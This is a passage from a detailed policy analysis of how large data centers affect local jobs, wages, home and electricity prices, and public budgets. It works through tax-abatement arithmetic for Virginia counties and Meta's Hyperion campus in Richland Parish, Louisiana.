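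A 3.5 percent gain in a county with 100,000 jobs would be 3,500 jobs, which raises the same difficulty as Bahar and Wright's 4,400. The estimates are this large partly because they cover more than one building. About half of the host counties in Bahar and Wright's May version later attracted more large data centers. Yue and Zeng also found larger gains in counties that added more data centers within five years of the first. A county that will get only one data center should expect a smaller gain than these averages.

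In the May version, Bahar and Wright also found no sign that host counties were taking jobs from their neighbors. Employment in neighboring counties rose slightly at first, then returned to about where it would have been without the data center. Across commuting zones, which group counties where people live and work, employment rose by 1.7 percent. These results use the older comparison group.

### City and country

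Yue and Zeng found that employment rose by 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties, but that the effects on jobs and wages elsewhere were negligible. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* gives their explanation. A data center needs contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers, which a city already has but a rural county often has to bring in from elsewhere. Yue and Zeng did find that unemployment fell slightly in rural counties, which suggests that some residents found work.

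Bahar and Wright's May version seems to contradict this, with gains of 5.6 percent in "rural" counties and 3.3 percent in "urban" ones. But they split their sample at the median, and the median host county had about 100,000 private jobs, so many of their "rural" counties were probably small metropolitan areas. Their result may mean only that a data center makes more difference in a small city than in a large one. Yue and Zeng's result is more relevant to a remote county.

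The type of data center may also matter, but the evidence for this has changed repeatedly. In the May version, information employment rose by 43 percent in counties with only hyperscale data centers but did not rise in counties with only colocation ones. Bahar and Wright's *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), a follow-up note published that month, attributed most of the difference to a category that includes web search and internet publishing. Telecommunications grew near both types.

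In the revision, telecommunications grows only in hyperscale counties, and data processing grows in both hyperscale and colocation counties. Brookings explains that a hyperscale campus needs high-capacity fiber and network operations centers, while the tenants of a colocation data center may have no local staff. That is plausible, but the hyperscale advantage moved from one industry to another between versions, and federal statisticians redefined some of these industries during the period. The advantage is therefore too uncertain to use in a forecast.

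Averages are a poor guide to what happens in any one county. Hicks, who directs an economic research center at Ball State University in Indiana, told Straight Arrow that "the variability of experience" is the story (*What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*). In his view, residents could be significantly better off if a data center pays its full property taxes, covers the cost of new power and water infrastructure, and shields nearby homes from noise and emissions.

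### Wages and home prices

Bahar and Wright first reported that wages rose by about 3 percent, both for people who kept their jobs and for new hires. In their revision, they found no change in wages for either group. A data center may pay its technicians well, but 100 or 200 jobs are too few to force other employers in most counties to raise wages.

The increase that Alvarez and colleagues found is consistent with this. Total wages on tax returns rose by 5.9 percent, but so did the number of returns. The counties had more people earning wages, and the average wages per return hardly changed. Within states, total wages rose slightly more than the number of returns.

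Yue and Zeng report that wages rose by 5 percent in the long term, and by more when a major technology company ran the data center. If the 5 percent refers to total pay, most of it came from the 3.5 percent rise in employment, and pay per worker rose by only about 1.5 percent.

The revised estimate is that home prices rise by 2 to 5 percent, or $5,000 to $12,500 on a $250,000 house. Homeowners gain if they sell or borrow against the house. Renters and first-time buyers are worse off if housing costs rise and their wages do not. The estimate is an average for a wide area, so it does not show how prices change for houses within earshot of the cooling fans.

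Alvarez and colleagues found a much larger effect. For each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue, home prices in 2020 were higher by 17.7 percent of their 1995 level, or about 8 percent of the 2020 price, since average prices had roughly doubled. The effect remains strong when comparing places within the same state. But homes in places with many college graduates may have become more expensive for other reasons, and the estimate based on the May version's instrument could include some of that increase. The newer version, which uses a better instrument, still finds sustained increases in home prices, and also finds that more water was withdrawn for public supply.

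### Electricity prices

Effects on electricity prices are harder to study than effects on jobs because most utilities charge the same rates across several counties, so a county with a data center may pay the same price as a neighbor without one. Yue and Zeng therefore used only counties where a utility's territory was local enough to isolate the effect. Retail prices there rose by about 5 percent after a data center began operating, or about $7.50 a month for a household that had been paying $150. They caution that this figure does not apply everywhere, and customers of large utilities may see a different change in price.

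Alvarez and colleagues found higher electricity prices in every period, but the effect nearly disappears when they compare counties within the same state. State regulators and large utilities set many of the rates, so rates may vary little within a state. In the newer version, the effects on electricity prices appear later than the effects on jobs.

The size of data centers' effect on electricity prices is also unclear, because the 2020 estimate could be in percent or in cents per kilowatt-hour. If it is in percent, prices rose by 0.9 percent for each 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue. But then the average county's electricity price would have risen by only 3.8 percent in 25 years, which is implausibly little. Cents per kilowatt-hour would make more sense, and the effect would then be 0.9 cents, which is a substantial increase.

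*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that doubling data center capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5 percent if household demand stays the same, with much smaller effects on prices for businesses. That could happen if a grid has spare capacity, because a large new customer then helps pay for existing power lines. If the utility has to build new lines and power plants, the effect on prices depends on who pays for them.

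All these studies compare places with more data centers to places with fewer, so they can miss a cost that everyone shares. Brookings reports that power supply costs in PJM, a grid region serving 65 million people in 13 states, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. That is about $8 billion, or roughly $120 per resident, although businesses would pay part of it. A comparison between counties in the region would not show this cost, because counties without data centers would share it. A town can reject a data center and still pay more for electricity because of data centers elsewhere.

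### What the data can show about gigawatt campuses

Bahar and Wright count any data center over 100,000 square feet as large, and they describe a modern hyperscale campus as drawing 100 to 500 megawatts. Many of the facilities behind these estimates are therefore much smaller than the projects counties are now considering.

The data centers in these studies are also older than those now being built for AI. Alvarez and colleagues' estimates stop in 2020, before the AI building boom. The other employment data run through 2024, but they can show six-year effects only for data centers that opened by 2018. Trends over time offer little guidance because the findings conflict. Hicks found smaller employment effects for more recent openings in Texas, perhaps because he could follow them for less time or because installation now takes less labor. The May version of Bahar and Wright's paper found larger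 effects for data centers that opened between 2015 and 2019 than for earlier ones.

Large data centers are also opening farther from cities. According to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, those due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city center, 26 percent farther than those of 2026. The typical large data center in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017, when only eight opened. A national average that includes many cities will probably overstate the lasting job gains in these more remote places.

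The older data are most useful for the years after construction. In those years, the industries closest to data centers gain some permanent jobs, and growth in the rest of a rural economy is hard to detect. A gigawatt campus will employ more people than an older data center, but nothing in these studies suggests that using more power will by itself attract other employers to a remote county.

They are much less useful for the construction period. A campus with several thousand builders could fill every rental home in a small county for five years and then leave them vacant. An average across counties with one or two ordinary data centers cannot predict that, or what happens to electricity prices when a single customer needs as much power as a large power plant produces. If the first servers in Boyce start running in 2027 as planned, six-year results won't be available until at least 2033.

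## What data centers add to and take from public budgets

A county that gains only 100 or 200 permanent jobs from a data center can still collect a lot of tax revenue. In the largest markets, local governments collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year from data centers and spend little on services for them. But most of that money depends on companies continuing to buy new equipment, and the state often gives up sales tax on those purchases.

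### Why the tax bill is large and why it shrinks

Justice and Shepherd averaged four large projects near Atlanta into one typical complex of three buildings, worth $2.28 billion. The land is worth $26 million, the buildings $452 million, and the servers and electrical equipment $1.81 billion, or 79 percent of the total. Georgia taxes 40 percent of market value, and the average local rate was 3.68 percent, for a tax bill of $33.6 million a year before abatements.

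It would take 5,700 houses at $400,000 each to match that value, and the families in them would probably send thousands of children to local schools, while a data center adds almost none. Officials in the five Virginia counties with the most data centers told JLARC that the industry costs them very little in services. Their assessment covers only county spending, not any effect on residents' electricity prices.

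Servers lose taxable value quickly. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4 percent, close to the rate in Loudoun County, Virginia. It values servers at 50 percent of purchase price in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and finally 10 percent. A company buys $100 million of servers. After five years, it either keeps them or replaces them with servers that cost the same.

| Year | Tax if the company replaces the servers | Tax if it keeps them |
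|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 3 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 4 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 5 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 6 | $2.0 million | $0.4 million |
| 7 | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 8 | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 9 | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| 10 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Total | $12.0 million | $8.0 million |

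A county with many data centers has a steadier income, because companies replace some servers every year. If they replace a fifth of their servers annually, the county collects $1.2 million every year. In the extreme case where all the companies stop replacing servers, revenue falls by 27 percent in the first year and by 67 percent within four years. Stretching the replacement cycle from five years to seven would cut average revenue by 19 percent, and Virginia officials report that more companies are moving to longer cycles.

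Revenue can also fall even if every company keeps replacing its servers. Much of the equipment bought during a building boom goes into new buildings, so when construction slows, total purchases drop, and the taxable value drops after them. But if each new generation of AI servers costs more than the last, replacement will raise the tax bill.

Buildings should hold their value longer than servers, but there is little history to confirm this. Lynn McKee of Georgia State University told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that nobody knows what a data center built to today's standards will be worth in five or ten years.

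### How school aid can cancel part of the gain

Many states give more school aid to districts with less taxable property. A simplified version of the formula is:

**state aid = (pupils × amount per pupil) − (required local tax rate × taxable property)**

In a hypothetical district with 2,000 pupils and $1 billion of taxable property, the state guarantees schools $12,000 per pupil, or $24 million in total. A required local property tax of 1 percent raises $10 million, and the state pays the other $14 million. If a data center adds $500 million of taxable property, the district raises $15 million and the state pays $9 million. The state saves $5 million, while the schools still receive $24 million.

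The district does benefit from any tax it levies above the required rate. If it already charged an extra 0.5 percent, it could collect $2.5 million more, or cut that extra rate by a third and collect the same amount as before.

A tax abatement can leave a school district worse off than if it had no data center. If the state aid formula counts property that the district has agreed not to tax, the district loses aid without receiving the revenue meant to replace it. If the formula excludes that property, taxpayers across the state make up the difference, as they did under Texas's Chapter 313 program. AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* reports that a school district in Morrow County, Oregon, lost $18 million in 2024 because of tax breaks for Amazon data centers. The loss to its classrooms would be smaller if state aid covered part of that amount.

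Virginia's school funding formula is unusually favorable to counties with data centers. It measures a county's ability to pay by its real estate, residents' income and retail sales, so servers, which count as personal property, have little effect on that measure. But schools also receive part of the state's sales tax, which the tax breaks for data centers reduce. In *Virginia schools losing millions from data center tax breaks*, Perez reports a Good Jobs First estimate that these breaks cost Virginia schools more than $250 million in a year.

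### Loudoun and Prince William

Loudoun depends more on data centers each year, though the available figures measure their share of slightly different totals. Data centers provided 31 percent of the county's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. Two years later, the county administrator put their share of general fund revenue at 38 percent, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis of county figures by the citizen group Loudoun Coalition, puts their share for fiscal 2027 at 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of the increase in tax revenue.

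If the data centers disappeared and Loudoun County kept spending the same amount, other taxpayers would have to pay 82 percent more in local taxes. This figure overstates what residents save, because the county has also used the data center revenue to expand its government. Spending by county departments grew an average of 10 percent a year from fiscal 2023 to 2027, and the latest budget adds 234 staff positions.

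Homeowners have benefited mainly through a lower tax rate. The proposed fiscal 2026 budget included the largest cut in at least a decade, to $0.805 per $100 of property value. The rate stayed there the next year, but officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about $141 because home values had risen, according to Blue Ridge Leader. The county cut its vehicle tax that year instead and kept the equipment rate at $4.15 per $100.

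Neighboring Prince William County expects $549.7 million from data centers and related computer equipment in fiscal 2027, up from about $52 million in fiscal 2020, according to Potomac Local. The 2027 amount is about 28 percent of the county's general fund tax revenue. Some of the growth came from higher tax rates. AI Now Institute notes that the county raised its tax on computer equipment from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100, and Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* describes a further increase from $4.15 to $4.50. The same budget cut the real estate rate from $0.906 to $0.865, which lowered the average property owner's bill by $56 from the previous year.

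Prince William residents therefore receive most of the benefit through services. Under a standing agreement, 57 percent of general revenue goes to the schools, and the county's transfer to them will rise by $127 million. If all the data center revenue came from equipment and companies stopped replacing it, the 27 percent drop in the earlier example would cost the county about $147 million in the first year, more than the increase for schools.

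Loudoun's supervisors have started to prepare for a slowdown. They created a reserve fund in 2023 to absorb swings in data center revenue, and Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* lists $47.7 million for it. They are also using data center taxes to pay for construction that the county would otherwise borrow for. Local taxes will pay for $1.25 billion of the current six-year building plan, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier. If revenue falls, a county can postpone a new road much more easily than it can lay off teachers and deputies.

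### Smaller places

Property taxes from about 30 data centers keep paying for new public buildings in Quincy, Washington, a formerly poor farm town, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city*. Mecklenburg County, a rural Virginia county with a Microsoft campus, told JLARC that data center revenue had helped it build new schools.

Louisa County, Virginia, used data center revenue to cut its personal property tax rate. An official quoted in Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* would rather give residents rebates than lower the real estate tax rate, because a lower rate would also reduce the data centers' tax bills.

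One data center can greatly change a small city's budget. Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, first expected $10 million a year in city taxes from a Meta data center. Daily Dodge's *Estimated Meta Tax Benefit to Beaver Dam Doubles* reports that a newer assessment raised the figure to about $20 million, compared with the city's $24 million operating budget. So forecasts of local revenue can be too low as well as too high. But the city can't yet spend the money on ordinary services, because Meta's payments go first to a tax incremental district, a zone where new property tax pays for the zone's development.

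De Soto, Kansas, a town of about 7,000, plans to rely on taxes and fees on a data center's electricity instead of its property. In Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*, the mayor predicts that a franchise fee and sales tax on the power used by a 600-megawatt data center will bring in $10 million a year, more than the city's $8.8 million budget. This revenue would not shrink as the servers age, but it would fall if the data center used less power, and there would be none if it never opened. De Soto is offering the developer a ten-year property tax abatement, after which the mayor expects another $2 million a year.

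Nathan Jensen, a political scientist who studied Texas's tax breaks, told Straight Arrow that such abatements are "undercutting exactly what you're trying to maximize". His criticism applies less to De Soto, which would keep most of the expected revenue, than to a city that depends on property tax.

### Promised values and assessed values

A developer's announced investment is a poor guide to taxable value. In Fulton County, Georgia, company officials have called a four-building QTS campus a multibillion-dollar investment, but the county values it at about $223 million, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, argues that appraisers ignore the values developers give in applications for tax breaks. The county's chief appraiser says its commercial assessments meet state standards. Servers may explain part of the gap, because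 tenants often own them and the county may assess them separately.

The Federation of American Scientists gathered taxable values from 2021 to 2026 for data centers in Loudoun County and the five counties that contain Seattle, Chicago, Dayton, Phoenix and most of Atlanta. Some records are missing years, and the group treats them as early indicators. The records can help show whether data center buildings hold their value. They leave out taxes on equipment, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the value of the typical Atlanta complex, so they can't show how much a county will collect.

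The Federation of American Scientists also suggests that developers should pay the community at least as much as they save in total from a tax abatement. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, does not meet this standard, because its tax rebates are worth about 29 times the payments to its community fund. The standard is too strict if the company would have gone elsewhere without the abatement, since the city would then have had no tax to give up.

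Meta chose Rosemount, Minnesota, for an $800 million data center (Twin Cities Business, *Meta Picks Rosemount for $800M Data Center*). According to Minnesota Reformer, the city says Meta could pay it up to $20 million in property tax over 20 years, or an average of $1 million a year. The county assessor expects a total bill of $2.6 million in 2028, which probably includes county and school taxes. The city would receive $1 million of that if its share were 38 percent. So far there is no sign that the city's estimate was too high.

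Still, a million dollars is only about 1.5 percent of Rosemount's 2024 revenue. The full bill is only 0.3 percent of the announced investment, whereas the typical Atlanta complex owes 1.5 percent of its market value before abatements. The main reason is probably that Minnesota generally doesn't tax business equipment as property. It also exempts data center equipment from sales tax, so neither the state nor the city gets much from the servers. Rosemount's revenue from the data center should at least be stable, because it doesn't depend on Meta buying new servers.

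### What Virginia gives up

Virginia lost $1.6 billion to its sales tax exemption for data centers in fiscal 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. That figure is from the state's annual financial report, according to an article in The Register reposted by Climateer Investing (2026). The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives a higher total of $1.94 billion, on $33.2 billion of exempt purchases.

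The two figures are consistent if the lower one leaves out the 1 percent local sales tax, which comes to $332 million. Pluribus News notes that the state's reported loss for the previous year also excluded local governments' losses. The companies estimated the $1.94 billion themselves, and state officials did not check it.

As in Texas and Ohio, the exemption has cost far more than forecast. When lawmakers renewed it in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute. In 2025, it cost 34 times that amount.

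### What "52 to 70 cents" means

The few states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents for every dollar of sales tax they exempt, according to Good Jobs First, as quoted in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*. The 52-cent loss matches JLARC's estimate that Virginia gets back 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it exempts. That is slightly more than the 41 cents it gets back from its average business incentive. Justice and Shepherd estimate a return of only about 9 cents per dollar for Georgia in fiscal 2025.

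These estimates include the state taxes that come from additional wages and spending. They leave out local property tax, which is the main public benefit of a data center, and the income that workers and businesses earn. They also count every exempted dollar as lost revenue, regardless of what share of the data centers would have been built in the state without the exemption.

Suppose JLARC's 48 cents assumes that 90 percent of data centers would not have come without the exemption, the rate Virginia's tax department uses. Virginia would then have collected only 10 cents of each exempted dollar without the exemption, so getting back 48 cents leaves it 38 cents ahead. At Georgia's estimated rate of 30 percent, Virginia gives up 70 cents it would have collected and gets back only 16, so it loses 54 cents. The same correction reduces Georgia's own loss from 91 cents to 61. Both corrected losses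 fall within the range of 52 to 70 cents, so the claim is reasonable if most data centers would have come anyway, but wrong if hardly any would.

Bahar and Wright give a reason to doubt the 90 percent figure for hyperscale data centers. They estimate that incentives equal only about 2 percent of construction investment at these campuses, and argue that power, land and fiber determine where companies build them. Incentives equal about 62 percent of investment at colocation data centers, so the exemption may matter more there.

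### How a county gains while its state loses

The industry replies that states should count local revenue too. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center company Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the exemption is "effectively a tax sourcing question", because it moves revenue from the state's sales tax to local property tax.

The Virginia Department of Taxation expects the investments and jobs reported for fiscal 2025 to produce $994 million in state tax and $2.08 billion in local tax over five years. The expected total is 1.6 times the sales tax waived.

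But some of that revenue would have come without the exemption. With the exemption, governments collect these other taxes but no sales tax on the equipment. Without it, they would collect both, but only from the projects that came anyway:

**gain from the exemption = other taxes − (1 − but-for rate) × (other taxes + waived sales tax)**

| Virginia, fiscal 2025, billions of dollars | State | Local and regional | Combined |
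|---|---|---|---|
| Other taxes over five years | 0.99 | 2.08 | 3.07 |
| Sales tax waived | 1.43 | 0.51 | 1.94 |
| Gain if the but-for rate is 90% | +0.75 | +1.82 | +2.57 |
| Gain if the but-for rate is 30% | −0.70 | +0.26 | −0.44 |
| But-for rate needed to break even | 59% | 20% | 39% |

Local governments gain from the exemption and the state loses at any but-for rate between 20 and 59 percent. Kimm is therefore right that the exemption shifts money from the state to local governments, but at 30 percent, local governments gain much less than the state gives up. The department's estimate of the gain at 90 percent is smaller, $628 million, because it subtracts the waived tax even on projects that would not have come without the exemption. The department lists this among the limits of its analysis.

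The table probably makes the exemption look better than it is. The department's model omits local tax breaks and treats existing data center jobs as though they might disappear without the exemption. Its omission of some smaller taxes, such as the one on electricity use, has the opposite effect.

The local gain is also very uneven. Residents of a Virginia county with no data centers share the state's loss but receive none of the property tax. A host county usually gives up its local sales tax on data center equipment. AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You* reports a projected loss of $1.1 billion for Georgia's local governments in 2026. For the typical Atlanta complex, a 3 percent local sales tax on equipment would raise about $54 million, or roughly two years of its property tax after abatements.

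Virginia has begun to recover some of the lost revenue at the state level. A budget enacted in June 2026 taxes the electricity that data centers use. Fairfax Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* puts the expected revenue at $600 million a year, a little over a third of the $1.6 billion the state reported losing in fiscal 2025.

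## A forecast of local returns for one campus, worked through

An announcement usually gives officials a number of jobs, an investment total and the outline of a tax break. Forecasting local returns from these takes simple arithmetic, but the result also depends on numbers that companies rarely announce. The method is easiest to see with a hypothetical project, so we start with one before applying it to Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

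### From promised jobs to added jobs

Suppose a company promises 300 permanent jobs, and the state and county forgo $300 million in tax revenue over 20 years. The deal costs $1 million per promised job. If the company creates only 150 jobs and the tax break stays the same, the cost is $2 million per job.

Some of those jobs would have come without the tax break. For the share that would come only because of it (the but-for rate), the table uses Georgia's estimated rate of 30 percent for data centers and a rate of 12 percent, which is close to the median for ordinary business incentives.

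| | But-for rate 30% | But-for rate 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs that appear | 150 | 150 |
| Jobs attributable to the subsidy | 45 | 18 |
| Tax forgone per attributable job | $6.7 million | $16.7 million |
| The same, counting only tax that governments would otherwise have collected | $4.7 million | $14.7 million |

For any single project, the number of attributable jobs is either 150 or zero. Forty-five is an average across many similar deals.

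Commuting and displacement reduce the gain to county residents. If 40 percent of the 45 workers live in other counties, 27 residents get jobs. If a quarter of those 27 leave local employers who cannot replace them, the net gain is about 20 jobs, at $15 million each. Spending at suppliers and shops would raise the 20 jobs to about 29, using the multiplier of 1.43 from the earlier county example.

### Is the project worth having, and is the subsidy worth paying?

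Cost per job leaves out the taxes that a data center still pays. Let R be those taxes, A the tax forgone, S the cost of public services for the project, and p the but-for rate. In the hypothetical deal, A is $15 million a year. Suppose R is $10 million and S is $2 million.

The project adds R − S, or $8 million a year, to public budgets. Compared with an empty field, it is worth having.

Whether to pay the subsidy is a separate question, because the alternative may be the same data center paying full tax. The formula for Virginia's exemption, with service costs added, gives the subsidy's yearly gain:

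(R − S) − (1 − p)(R + A − S) = **p(R − S) − (1 − p)A**

At a but-for rate of 30 percent, this is 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 15, a loss of $8.1 million a year. The subsidy breaks even when p = A ÷ (R − S + A), which is 15 ÷ 23, or about 65 percent. Below that rate, the subsidy loses money even if officials are right that the project itself helps the budget.

The county might accept a loss to get the jobs. At 30 percent, the subsidy brings 45 jobs on average, so the county would have to value each one at $180,000 a year to make up the $8.1 million.

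The formula assumes that the subsidy secures the project and that the company would otherwise build either the same campus or nothing. If the company would have built a smaller campus without help, the formula understates what the subsidy achieved. If the company might turn the offer down, the expected gain or loss shrinks, because a tax break costs nothing if the company doesn't build. Roads and pipes still cost money in that case, as Wisconsin found with Foxconn. The formula also treats every year as identical and all governments as one budget, and S excludes noise, rents and electricity prices unless someone puts a value on them.

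### What Meta promised and what Louisiana gave

Richland Parish has about 20,000 people and is one of the poorest parishes in Louisiana. Louisiana Economic Development describes the original December 2024 plan for Hyperion in *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized* and the larger July 2026 plan in *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The newer infrastructure figure is from Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026).

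| | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | More than $50 billion |
| Floor area | 4 million square feet | Nearly 10 million square feet |
| Permanent jobs | 500 or more | About 1,000 |
| Indirect jobs, state estimate | More than 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Construction jobs at peak | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Local infrastructure | More than $200 million | More than $1 billion |

Investment grew fivefold while permanent jobs only doubled, so the investment per job rose from $20 million to $50 million.

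Louisiana exempts the campus's equipment from state and local sales tax for 20 years. The state can extend the exemption by ten years, according to the legislature's fiscal note on the original bill (O'Dell, 2024, *Sales and Use Tax Rebate for Data Centers*). A data center qualifies with 50 jobs and $200 million of investment, and the tax break has no cap.

The Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority's *Economic Development Financing Term Sheet* (2024) is a draft, so the signed contract may differ. Under the draft, Meta would pay no property tax on equipment for 30 years. Its property tax on buildings would range from 40 percent of the normal amount, if it invested $5 billion and created 300 jobs, down to 20 percent, if it invested at least $10 billion and created 500 jobs.

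If Meta missed its job target two years in a row, its tax would rise by 1.8 times the percentage shortfall. With 400 jobs instead of 500, it would owe 36 percent of the normal tax on its equipment. At the parish's tax rate, $10 billion of equipment would normally owe about $124 million a year, so the penalty would be about $45 million, or $450,000 per missing job. The average salary at the campus should be about $75,000, so hiring the missing workers would cost far less than paying the penalty. Few clawbacks in other data center deals are this strong.

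But Meta's job target stops at 500, however much it invests, and the jobs can be anywhere in Louisiana. Unless the final contract changed this, Meta could create only half of the 1,000 jobs it now promises without owing a penalty. *Meta to receive over $3 billion in tax breaks* (highplainsdem, 2026), a forum post, quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek article based on documents from the deal. According to the article, Meta promised 300 jobs by 2031 and 500 by 2035, with no requirement to hire locally.

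### Whether Meta needed the tax break

The evidence that the subsidy mattered is stronger here than in most deals. Riegel (2025) interviewed 12 participants for *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center*. At a meeting in February 2024, Meta's representatives said they liked the Richland site but would not build without a sales tax exemption on equipment. Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas already offered similar incentives. Louisiana's legislators could not pass a new exemption in that session, so they rewrote a rural broadband bill to give data centers a rebate, then turned the rebate into an exemption in November.

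*Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026) quotes Susan Bourgeois, the state's economic development secretary, describing Meta's position as "If you don't have this, we will not consider your state." Bourgeois negotiated the deal, so she has reason to call it necessary, and BMW's dealings with South Carolina show that companies bluff. But Meta had a lot of money at stake. *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Sherwood News estimate that the campus needs $35 billion of GPUs. At Louisiana's average combined sales tax rate of 9.56 percent, the tax on those GPUs would be about $3.3 billion, which Meta could have avoided by building in an exempt state.

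That makes a high but-for rate plausible for the sales tax exemption. It is less plausible for the property tax break, because Meta received both and nobody has shown that it needed both. O'Dell noted before the deal that companies could combine several incentives, making it unclear which, if any, would attract them. A reasonable range for the whole package is 30 to 90 percent. Even at 90 percent, much of what Louisiana gains might otherwise have gone to another state.

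### How many jobs residents might gain

Meta will probably create most of the permanent jobs it promises. At JLARC's ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet, a campus of 10 million square feet would need about 2,000 people, half of them contractors.

Predicting who will get the jobs is harder. Grow NELA, the development organization for northeast Louisiana, commissioned a forecast from the consultancy Ginovus for the original $10 billion campus and the power plants that the utility Entergy is building to supply it. In Grow NELA's *Regional Economic Impact Analysis* (2025), Ginovus expected 545 permanent jobs and assigned 518 of them to residents of ten parishes, including 326 to residents of Richland and neighboring Ouachita, where the city of Monroe is. Ginovus divided the jobs by population, which would give Richland's own residents only about 36, though people who live near the site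 will probably get more than a population-based share.

If the proportions hold for the larger campus, about 600 of the 1,000 permanent jobs would go to residents of the two parishes. The steps from the hypothetical example then give a range:

| Residents of Richland and Ouachita | But-for rate 30% | But-for rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs attributable to the subsidy | 180 | 540 |
| After a quarter leave employers who cannot replace them | 135 | 405 |
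| With supplier and household spending (multiplier of 1.43) | about 190 | about 580 |

The state promises 2,900 jobs in its announcement. That figure is gross, covers the wider region, and relies on an optimistic multiplier. Louisiana Economic Development expects 1.9 indirect jobs for each permanent job, while Ginovus used national statistics and expected 1.4. Even 1.4 may be too high for a rural region that has to bring in many of its suppliers.

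The share of workers whose old jobs go unfilled, a quarter, is a guess, but some displacement is likely. Unemployment in the region was about 5 percent, which Ginovus described as near full employment, and campus jobs should pay over 60 percent more than the average local job.

### How much tax governments might gain or lose

Nobody knows how much tax Louisiana will forgo. ITEP, a tax policy think tank, points out that lawmakers created the tax break without an official cost estimate. O'Dell warned only that the state might lose "tens of millions of dollars or more" each year. Mckendry, a reporter for The Center Square, found that the revenue department still cannot estimate the cost. Even states with several years of data struggle to estimate it. Georgia raised its forecast for a single year from $327 million to $2.5 billion in eight months, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's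 *DATA SURGE* (2026).

Published estimates of Meta's tax savings on Hyperion range from Sherwood's $3.3 billion to "up to $10 billion", a New York Times figure cited by Minnesota Reformer. The lower estimate covers sales tax on one set of GPUs for the original campus, while the higher one appeared around the time Meta announced the expansion. Dividing each by the number of permanent jobs promised at the time gives $6.6 million per job for the original plan and $10 million for the larger one. With a but-for rate of 30 to 90 percent, the cost per job attributable to the tax break is between $7 million and $33 million. It could be higher still, because Meta would save $13.4 billion over 20 years if it bought $35 billion of GPUs every five years.

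Ginovus forecast that property tax under the original plan would peak at $143 million a year before tax breaks and about $42 million after them. Its totals imply that only about $8 million of the $42 million would come from Meta, which pays a fifth of the normal tax on its buildings and nothing on its equipment. The other $34 million would come from Entergy's power plants. The parish may collect less, because Riegel reports that negotiators also worked on an industrial tax exemption for Entergy, which Ginovus does not list among its assumptions.

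The next table applies the break-even formula to both versions of the campus. For the original, the tax forgone is $165 million a year of sales tax (Sherwood's estimate spread over 20 years) plus $101 million of property tax. For the expansion, it is $10 billion spread over 20 years. The service costs are guesses, and the tax still paid on the larger campus is a rough projection that scales Meta's building tax with floor area and Entergy's tax with the number of power plants, which rises from three to ten.

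| Millions of dollars a year, state and local | $10 billion campus | $50 billion campus |
|---|---|---|
| Tax still paid (R) | 47 | 140 |
| Service costs (S) | 5 | 10 |
| Tax forgone (A) | 266 | 500 |
| Project's gain (R − S) | +42 | +130 |
| Subsidy's gain if the but-for rate is 90% | +11 | +67 |
| Subsidy's gain if the but-for rate is 30% | −174 | −311 |
| But-for rate needed to break even | 86% | 79% |

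Both versions of the project look worthwhile, at least for public budgets. But the subsidy pays for itself only if Meta almost certainly would have gone elsewhere without it, as Bourgeois says. Without the tax from Entergy's power plants, the break-even rate would be about 97 percent for either version.

Local governments lose a larger share of the exempted sales tax in Louisiana than in Virginia, where the state forgoes most of it. In O'Dell's example, $200 million of exempt spending costs the state $8.9 million and local governments $10.2 million. At that rate, exempting $35 billion of GPUs costs local governments about $1.8 billion. Richland Today's *Meta site impact felt in Richland Parish* puts the parish's entire sales tax collections at $19.3 million for the year ending July 2024.

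For now, construction is bringing in far more revenue than the parish has ever had. The parish collected $38 million in sales tax in the first quarter of 2026, six times as much as a year earlier, according to Louisiana Radio Network's *Meta's $50 billion AI data center already driving economic growth* (2026). Meta still pays a 1 percent local tax on some purchases, which the parish spends on bonuses for school employees. Some teachers received more than $50,000, Lake reports. But Scott Franklin, a director of the local chamber of commerce, told The Wall Street Journal that "sales tax at that level may be somewhat temporary". A forecast should therefore treat construction revenue as a one-time gain, and a parish that uses it for permanent salaries will need another way to fund them when construction ends.

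### What past evidence cannot settle

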